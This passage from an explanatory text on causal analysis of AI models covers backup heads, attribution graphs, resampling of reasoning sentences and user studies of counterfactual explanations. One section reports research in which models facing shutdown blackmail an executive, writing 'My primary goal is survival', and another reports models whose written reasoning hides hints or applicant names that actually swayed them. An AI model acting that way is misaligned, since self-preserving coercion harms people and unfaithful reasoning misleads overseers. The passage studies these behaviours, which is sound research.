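Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the low patching scores of the backups to negative interaction, as with the "or" gate. Denoising instead of noising doesn't solve the problem. The heads that detect the repeated name matter only when other heads are active too, so denoising gives them scores near 0. In GPT-2 Medium, a larger version, the two tests ranked the heads very differently on this task, with a correlation of 0.15. In GPT-2 Small, the correlation was 0.996 when the two prompts differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural. When many components interact, removing more of them can have a smaller effect. Removing all 144 heads from GPT-2 Small lowers the margin by 3.68, less than removing only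 the 26 heads in the circuit.

True overdetermination, in which two components are active at once and either alone would be enough, is harder to document. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model and thought such components usually add to each other's effects. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), Chen and colleagues sorted the links of the "Mary" circuit into "and", "or" and additive gates. The "or" gates mostly joined components in nearby layers.

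### Was the backup ever silent?

Ahmad and colleagues dispute that anything switches on when a component disappears. On their account, some components always push against a main signal, in proportion to its strength. Removing the signal also removes the push, which then looks like a repair. They express the contribution E of such a component as

E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is the strength of the main signal. It is 1 in the normal run, 0 with the signal neutralised and −1 with the signal reversed. The constant "own" is the component's contribution when λ is 0. If γ is negative, the component contributes more as the signal weakens.

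Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four models from different developers that judged whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The team weakened and then reversed that signal in steps and measured how 81 downstream components responded. Sixty-eight responded reliably, 52 of them with a negative γ. A straight line fitted at strengths of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ fairly well, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. If a component switched on at a threshold, its response would have stayed flat up to that point and then jumped. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same law, all with a negative γ.

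Gong and colleagues' measurements support the gradual picture. The backups contributed 0.57 to the margin before the removal and 1.68 after it, and the contribution grew as more name movers were removed. By this measure, the backups already had a positive effect before the removal, whereas Ahmad and colleagues describe opposition. But the two studies measure slightly different things, since the figures of 0.57 and 1.68 leave out effects that pass through later components.

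The causal verdict doesn't depend on who is right, because a witness only has to be a variable that would otherwise have changed. Suppose the model answers "Mary" if A + B is above 0, and B = ½ − A. In the actual case, A is 1 and B is −½, so the sum is ½. If A is removed (set to 0), B rises to ½ and the sum stays at ½. If A is removed while B is held at −½, the sum falls to −½ and the answer changes. A is therefore an actual cause, even though B was active throughout and worked against the answer.

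The study also matters for but-for tests, because setting a component to zero, or to its average, can neutralise its signal on one prompt and reverse it on another. Zero is one alternative value among many, as black is for a pixel, so anyone who claims that a component caused an answer should state which alternative they used.

### What an attribution graph reports

Ablation studies usually concern a behaviour across many prompts. The attribution graphs that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2025 describe the steps behind one token on one prompt, which brings them closer to the question of actual causes. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave an 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed it with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word activates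 features for writing its first letter, and these features promote a feature for writing "DAG".

To build such a graph, the researchers proceed as follows:

1. They train a second network to imitate parts of the model using features, units that are easier to interpret than neurons.
2. For the chosen prompt, they add corrections for the imitation's errors and freeze some of the model's operations, including its attention patterns, at their actual values. The result reproduces the model's scores exactly.
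3. They draw an edge between two features with a weight equal to the activity of the first times a fixed number. The input of each feature is then the sum of its incoming edges.
4. They remove the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by 20%.

Without the corrections, the imitation chose the same next token as the model on only half of the test prompts, and even with them it could reach the right scores through different internal steps. Ameisen and colleagues therefore change the activity of features in the original model and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. They report general agreement, with some deviations.

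An edge measures a contribution, so it has the same limitation as a Shapley score. Suppose two features each add 1 to the input of a third. If the third becomes active above 0.5, either feature is enough to activate it. If it becomes active above 1.5, both are necessary. Both edges have a weight of 1 in either case, so an intervention is needed to find out whether the third feature would still be active if one of the other two were removed.

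The graph contains only features that were active on the prompt, so a silent backup does not appear in it. That is correct for a list of causes, but readers have no warning that removing an important feature may change nothing. Someone who checks the graph by removing that feature might wrongly conclude that it played no part. Holding the inactive features at zero during the check would avoid this mistake.

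Freezing attention hides other causes. The word "National" has little influence in the "DAG" graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by directing attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain why the model attends where it does.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that also takes images, but still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit. *ADAG* (2026) describes the graphs automatically. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model sort the features into groups. For 97 of 100 prompts about capitals that required an intermediate step, the language model found a group for that step. These three papers do not change what an edge in the graph means. *WASD* (2026) is closer to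 the causal definitions because it searches for neurons that are a sufficient condition for an output.

### Did one sentence of the reasoning cause the answer?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Each sentence becomes input for what the model writes next, so the sentences are possible causes of the answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied these sentences in a 14-billion-parameter model, using ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The study used one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, and the solutions averaged 144 sentences.

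One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and each of the other four digits takes four binary digits. The model's reasoning was leading to 20, which is the result of counting four binary digits for every base-16 digit, until sentence 13, where it set out to convert the number to decimal first. It got 419,430 and used that to find the correct answer.

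An older way to test a sentence is to interrupt the model immediately afterwards and force it to answer. At sentence 13 this always produces a wrong answer, because the model has a good plan but has not carried it out. Bogdan and colleagues let it continue instead:

1. They keep the text before the sentence and have the model continue from there 100 times.
2. They do the same with the sentence included.
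3. From the first set, they discard the runs in which the model replaced the sentence with one of similar meaning.
4. They compare how often each final answer occurs in the two sets.

For the comparison they use the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If p(a) is the share of runs with answer a when the sentence is present, and p′(a) the share when it is absent, the sentence's importance is

Σ p′(a) × log [p′(a) / p(a)]

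which is 0 if the sentence makes no difference. Suppose the model answers 19 in 80% of runs with sentence 13 and in 40% without it, and 20 in the rest. The importance is then 0.4 × log(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38 with natural logarithms.

Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step were more important than calculations. A calculation may be necessary for the answer, but once the model has written a plan, it tends to carry out that plan across sampled continuations.

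A second test, similar to ablation, blocked all attention to a sentence and measured the effect on each later sentence. Its results correlated positively with the resampling results in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20. Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention is meant to isolate direct effects, while resampling also includes indirect ones.

Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not fully handle overdetermination or the model's correction of its own errors. If a model would have made the same plan two sentences later, the sentence that first states the plan gets a low score, even if that sentence is the one the model followed.

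### When a removed sentence comes back

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, studies this problem in a case where the reason for an action matters more. In the test, an AI model works as a company's email assistant. The emails reveal that an executive is about to shut the model down and that he is having an affair. Some models then threaten to expose him, and their reasoning includes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." To test whether such sentences caused the blackmail, the researchers took 20 runs that led to blackmail from each of four models and sampled 100 continuations for every sentence.

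They introduced two measures for ideas that return after removal. Resilience is the number of times one has to resample before an idea stops returning. After each resampling, a program finds the new sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the two are similar enough, the model resamples from there. The other, "counterfactual++ importance", is the importance score from *Thought Anchors* with a stricter filter that keeps only runs in which nothing similar to the removed sentence appears at any later point.

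All types of sentence looked about equally important by the ordinary score, but by the stricter one, sentences that formed a plan mattered most and those about self-preservation scored only 0.001 to 0.003. For two equally likely outcomes, that is a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences about self-preservation were also the easiest to remove, usually within one to four rounds. Macar and colleagues suggest that they were rationalisations more than reasons, but add that this is not definitive evidence about self-preservation in these models, because a model's written reasoning can differ from its internal processing.

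The stricter score resembles a test with a witness, though *Thought Branches* does not describe it this way. A plan that returns after its removal is like a backup head. The model did not need to restate the plan in the original run, and the score considers only runs where the removed plan never returns.

Unlike a witness, which an intervention holds in place, the stricter score merely selects runs in which the idea happens not to return. This can exaggerate the importance of plans, because a model that is going to blackmail someone will nearly always write down a plan first. Runs without any plan are therefore mostly runs without blackmail, whatever effect the removed sentence had. A cleaner test would stop the model from restating the plan and leave everything else to chance. The objection applies less to the low score for self-preservation, since selecting runs without such statements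 barely changed how often the models blackmailed someone.

The effect of replacing a sentence also depends on where the replacement comes from. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences of doubt or ethical concern into the model's reasoning. When they wrote these by hand or copied them from other runs, the rate of blackmail barely changed. Sentences that the model itself had produced at that point, selected from many samples for the right meaning, had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. In the blackmail test, the model ignored about 25% of the handwritten insertions but only 11% of its own. A handwritten or copied sentence is an alternative value that the model would hardly ever produce at that point, so a weak effect from inserting one is poor evidence that the original sentence was not a cause.

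### Holding the randomness fixed

Resampling sentences, like re-running agents, shows only how a change affects the probability of an outcome. In the invented figures, sentence 13 raised the chance of a correct answer from 40% to 80%, but the model might have reached 19 without it in this run.

One proposal is to make the random draws part of the context, so that someone who removes the sentence reuses the draws from the original run. Suppose, for simplicity, that one random number u between 0 and 1 determines the answer. The model answers 19 when u is below 0.8 if the sentence is present, and when u is below 0.4 if it is removed. In a run that produced 19, the sentence was a but-for cause exactly when u was at least 0.4. If nobody recorded u, the probability that the sentence was a but-for cause is 0.4/0.8, or 1/2.

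That figure depends on how the program turns the random number u into an answer. Suppose instead that, without the sentence, the model answers 19 if u is 0.6 or more. This still happens 40% of the time, but every original run with u below 0.6 would have ended differently, so the probability that the sentence made the difference is 0.6/0.8, or 3/4. Resampling gives 80% with the sentence and 40% without it under both rules, so no number of runs can distinguish them. Resampling can only show that the probability of necessity, PN, lies between 1/2 and 3/4.

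Real models make a new random draw for every token. If the replacement sentence is three tokens longer than the original, whoever runs the test must decide whether the next sentence reuses the draws from the same positions or the draws that produced the same words. The definition of actual cause doesn't settle this, and the choice can change the result. The test also requires a record of the draws, which users of a company's model rarely have.

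Beckers' nondeterministic causal models are the latest development of the definition that Urbaniak and colleagues mention. They don't hold random draws fixed, and they require only that the outcome might have been different. That condition is too easy to meet with sampled text, because the model might give almost any answer after almost any change, so nearly every earlier sentence would be a cause.

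Macar and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from randomness. They argue that researchers should study the whole range of possible runs instead of one. This is good advice for anyone who wants to predict or prevent blackmail, but someone investigating a single incident still has to ask what caused it, and the answer may be only a probability.

### Causes that the text leaves out

The cause of an answer may also be missing from the written reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. They selected 40 questions on which the model chose the hinted answer more often with the hint than without it, by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint from the question, kept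 the first few sentences of that reasoning, and let the model continue.

The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the old reasoning was kept. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence, because the hint had influenced many small choices. For example, models with a hint wrote "Wait", which often introduces a correction, 30% less often. The hint and the sentences can both be causes of one answer, because the hint acts partly through the sentences, but someone who read the reasoning would not learn about the hint.

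The same happened when a model decided whether to invite a job applicant to interview. The researchers changed only the applicant's name, to suggest a different ethnicity and gender, and the model's reasoning almost never mentions such traits. Yet a regression attributed 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision to differences in what the model wrote, such as whether it called the applicant overqualified. That figure is an average over eight résumés, and the result was statistically significant for only five. It is weaker evidence than the transplanted reasoning because the researchers did not intervene on the reasoning itself.

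A model might also compute an answer internally and write little or no reasoning. Resampling sentences could not then reveal the cause, so researchers would have to look among the components. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) combines the two approaches by building attribution graphs for selected tokens of the reasoning and comparing them with what the model wrote. Its graphs come from an imitation of the model, so a mismatch can mean either that a cause is missing from the written reasoning or that the imitation works differently from the model.

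## A blood-alcohol app: what people do with causes and counterfactuals

Researchers seldom check whether explanations of AI decisions help the people who read them. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, only 21% of which tested them with users. Their own experiment used SafeLimit, a simulated app that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app applies a standard formula to five facts: units of alcohol drunk, body weight, time spent drinking, gender, and whether the stomach is full or empty.

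The 127 participants came from an online panel. In each of 40 training cases, they saw the five facts about a person and predicted the app's decision. They then saw the right answer with one sentence about it, which depended on their group:

- The causal group read, for example, "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units".
- The counterfactual group read that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4.
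- The control group read only "John is over the limit".

All three groups then predicted the app's decisions in 40 new cases, without feedback or explanations. Finally, they rated their satisfaction with the explanations and their trust in the app, with each rating on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average accuracy over both sets of cases and the average total of the ratings.

| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
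|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group made about two more correct predictions in every 40 than the control group, a statistically significant difference. The causal group's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of either group, so the experiment doesn't show that counterfactuals teach people more than causes do, or that causes teach them anything.

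However, participants given counterfactuals rated their satisfaction with the explanations significantly higher than those given causes, and they trusted the app more. The causal group's ratings were even lower than those of people given no explanation, although that difference was not significant. Counterfactuals improved understanding slightly compared with no explanation, but their clear advantage over causes was that people liked them more. Warren and colleagues warn that such explanations could make people feel better about a system without giving them any insight into how it works.

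With practice, participants' predictions improved between the two sets of cases when they had to consider gender or a full stomach, but not when they had to consider weight, units or drinking time. The pattern was the same whichever sentences they had read. Warren's doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), adds experiments with 136 and 211 people and reaches the same overall conclusion, that counterfactuals are slightly better than causal explanations for understanding and that users prefer them.

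### Familiar and unfamiliar decisions

Four later experiments compared SafeLimit with ChemSafe, an invented app that judges whether a chemical is safe to handle. ChemSafe used the same cases with the features renamed, such as body weight to exposure limit. In the first experiment, 177 people rated the helpfulness of 16 explanations and then predicted 16 new decisions. They found counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations, but their predictions were equally accurate with either.

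Familiarity made a larger difference. Participants predicted 66% of SafeLimit's decisions correctly and 56% of ChemSafe's. Since both apps follow the same logic, most of that gap probably comes from what people already know about alcohol. Another experiment supports this. The researchers reversed every decision and explanation, so that the app was always wrong, and 184 new participants predicted only 42% of SafeLimit's decisions correctly, worse than guessing. They were apparently predicting what a working app would do. Accuracy in a familiar domain is therefore a poor measure of how much someone has learned about the AI system from an explanation.

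When 173 people had to decide for themselves whether they would drive or handle the chemical, their decisions agreed with the app more often after counterfactuals than after causal explanations, but only in cases with a good outcome, such as being under the limit. For bad outcomes, causal explanations worked better. This may be because an explanation makes more of an impression when it mentions the bad outcome. Counterfactuals mention it when the person was under the limit, and causal explanations mention it when the person was over.

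People can also draw false conclusions from counterfactuals. In a separate experiment, counterfactual explanations of an AI system's predictions changed people's beliefs about what causes what in the real world, although the system had learned only correlations. Someone who reads that having a safety deposit box would have changed a prediction may conclude that renting one makes people better borrowers.

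### "Because" without a causal model

None of these studies computed actual causes, but the "because" sentences in the 2022 experiment were still true of the app. The researchers took a random case, changed one feature step by step until the app's decision changed, and discarded the case if it never did. The feature named in each sentence was therefore a but-for cause of the decision.

This selection also removed every case in which a formal definition would have been useful. No decision had two sufficient reasons, as the granted loan did, and none involved a backup, as Billy and Cindy's rejection of the religious applicant did. Participants never had to interpret a joint cause, a witness or a safeguarded variable, so the studies can't show whether people would understand them.

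The comparison was also uneven. "Because he drank 4 units" repeats a figure that was already on the screen, while the counterfactual adds that 3 units would not have put John over the limit. Warren and colleagues suggest that this missing information may explain the low ratings. Under Beckers' definition, the explanation would be that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units rather than 3, which contains the same information as the counterfactual. The low ratings are evidence against the shorter explanation, and a fair test of actual causes would use the longer one.

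Recent studies have not compared causal explanations with attribution scores either, though several come close. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) gives people Shapley scores, rules, similar cases or counterfactuals for loan decisions, but no causal explanations. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) compares causal and counterfactual explanations of a smart home in a study of 17 people, but leaves out attribution. *CoAX* (Lim, 2026) studies how people predict AI decisions when given attribution scores, general importance scores or no explanation.

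Such a comparison matters because a more accurate explanation is not necessarily more useful. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) separates the requirement that an explanation accurately reflect the AI model's reasoning from the requirement that this accuracy improve people's understanding. The formal definitions address only the first requirement.

### Choosing one cause among many

Each of SafeLimit's explanations mentioned one feature, and the researchers used each of the five features in an equal number of cases. People who explain something to each other don't choose causes so that each is mentioned equally often. They also rarely list every cause, whereas an algorithm such as CausEx lists them all, with a median of 23 for each flagged household.

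Miller argues in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that people seldom expect the complete cause of an event and are good at selecting one or two causes from a very large number. In two experiments in Warren's thesis, with 213 and 313 people, participants generally preferred simple explanations, although this preference depended partly on how probable the explanations were.

Miller also argues that explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of a particular alternative, which he calls the foil. If an AI system labels a picture "spider" and the user expected "beetle", it is enough to say that the animal has eight legs instead of six. The explanation can leave out everything that spiders and beetles have in common, even if the classifier relied on it. The foil also shows which part of the system's reasoning the user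 doesn't understand. Miller criticises systems that give two complete explanations, one for each label, because the user then has to find the difference.

A foil doesn't always narrow the choice to one cause. If John asks why he was over the limit rather than under it, his drinks, his weight and his empty stomach may all qualify. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, therefore rank causes by normality. They extend the causal model by ordering possible situations from more to less normal. "Normal" may mean statistically common, or in keeping with a law, a moral rule or the way a machine is supposed to work. A cause ranks higher if changing it would have avoided the outcome in a more normal situation. People call the highest-ranking cause "the" cause.

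Their main argument for this addition is that equations alone cannot account for people's judgements. Suppose an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. The victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, and this equation has the same form as the one for the fire that either match could start. But most people would not say the antidote caused the survival. The antidote would have mattered only if someone had poisoned the coffee. People don't normally do that, so the ordering can exclude this possibility.

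### The green ball and the blue ball

*Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection* (Quillien and Lucas, 2023) uses a game to show how normality affects the choice between two necessary causes. One box contains one green ball and nine black ones, and another contains four blue balls and six black ones. A player draws one ball from each box and wins only if neither is black. Alice draws the green ball and a blue ball, and wins.

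She would have lost if either ball had been black, so each is a but-for cause with a responsibility of 1. The probability of drawing green is only 0.1, against 0.4 for blue. If we change only the green ball to black, we get a black ball and a blue one, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If we change only the blue ball to black, we get a green ball and a black one, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Black and blue is the more normal combination, so the green ball is the better cause in Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking.

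Quillien and Lucas reach the same verdict by another route. They propose that people imagine many ways the game could have gone and judge how strongly each ball is correlated with winning. If g and b are the probabilities of green and blue, the correlations are

Green: √[b(1 − g) / (1 − gb)] = √(0.4 × 0.9 / 0.96) = 0.61

Blue: √[g(1 − b) / (1 − gb)] = √(0.1 × 0.6 / 0.96) = 0.25

In their theory, people also favour possibilities close to what actually happened. If people keep each ball's actual colour half the time and imagine a new draw otherwise, the correlations become 0.72 and 0.52, and green still comes first.

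The order changes if one coloured ball is enough to win. Each cell in the table gives the figure for green, then blue. The Shapley scores measure each ball's effect on the average chance of winning.

| | Both balls necessary | Either ball enough |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Correlation with winning | 0.61, 0.25 | 0.36, 0.88 |
| Shapley scores | 0.63, 0.33 | 0.27, 0.27 |

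People's judgements follow the second row. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) cites five experimental papers in which people chose the abnormal cause when both causes were necessary and the normal one when either was enough. Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking predicts only the first half of this pattern. When either ball is enough, Alice loses only if both balls are black. This is true whichever cause we test, so the ranking gives a tie. In four new experiments, Quillien and Lucas found that their theory fitted people's judgements better than the alternatives they tested.

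The Shapley scores also rank the rare ball first when both balls are necessary, because they compare each ball with an average draw. An attribution score with the right baseline can therefore match the cause people select in a case where responsibility is equal for both causes.

### Should a system choose as people do?

According to a widely held view that Quillien and Lucas describe, people select causes that would lead to the same effect in other situations, because such causes are useful for prediction and intervention. For example, lightning explains a forest fire better than oxygen does, because oxygen is nearly always present without a fire.

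But a common cause can be the one someone most needs to know about. In some of the SafeLimit cases, a change of gender alone would have changed the decision. If a woman in one of these cases had also drunk an unusually large amount, most people would probably say that the drinks put her over the limit. Leaving out her gender does little harm here, since alcohol affects men and women differently. If a lender's software used gender in the same way, an explanation that mentioned only a woman's unusually large debts would be true, but it would leave out her best ground for a complaint.

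Copying the pattern for sufficient causes is just as risky. In the case of the religious and unqualified job applicant, people will tend to cite the missing qualification if few applicants are religious and many are unqualified. A system that copied this tendency would conceal the discrimination.

People's preferences would not reliably correct this. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), 19.3% of the written responses favoured or rejected an explanation because of features the participant considered critical or unnecessary. Some participants thought gender, age and other demographic features were irrelevant to the AI system's decision. Explanations designed to satisfy them would leave out those features even when the system had used them.

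Halpern and Hitchcock accept that normality can be subjective and depend on values, but they reply that a causal model's equations are objective once someone has chosen suitable variables. They add that anyone who calls something normal can be asked to defend it, as a lawyer would be in court. In *What Explains Causal Selection?*, Woodward similarly argues that selection is only one kind of causal judgement, so the influence of social norms on it does not threaten the objectivity of causal claims in general.

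This suggests that a system should first find the causes without considering what is normal, and then use normality to decide which to mention first, as long as the others remain available. Where possible, the choice should depend on what the person asked. If a woman asks why the lender refused her but approved a man with the same finances, her unusually large debts cannot be the answer, because his are just as large.
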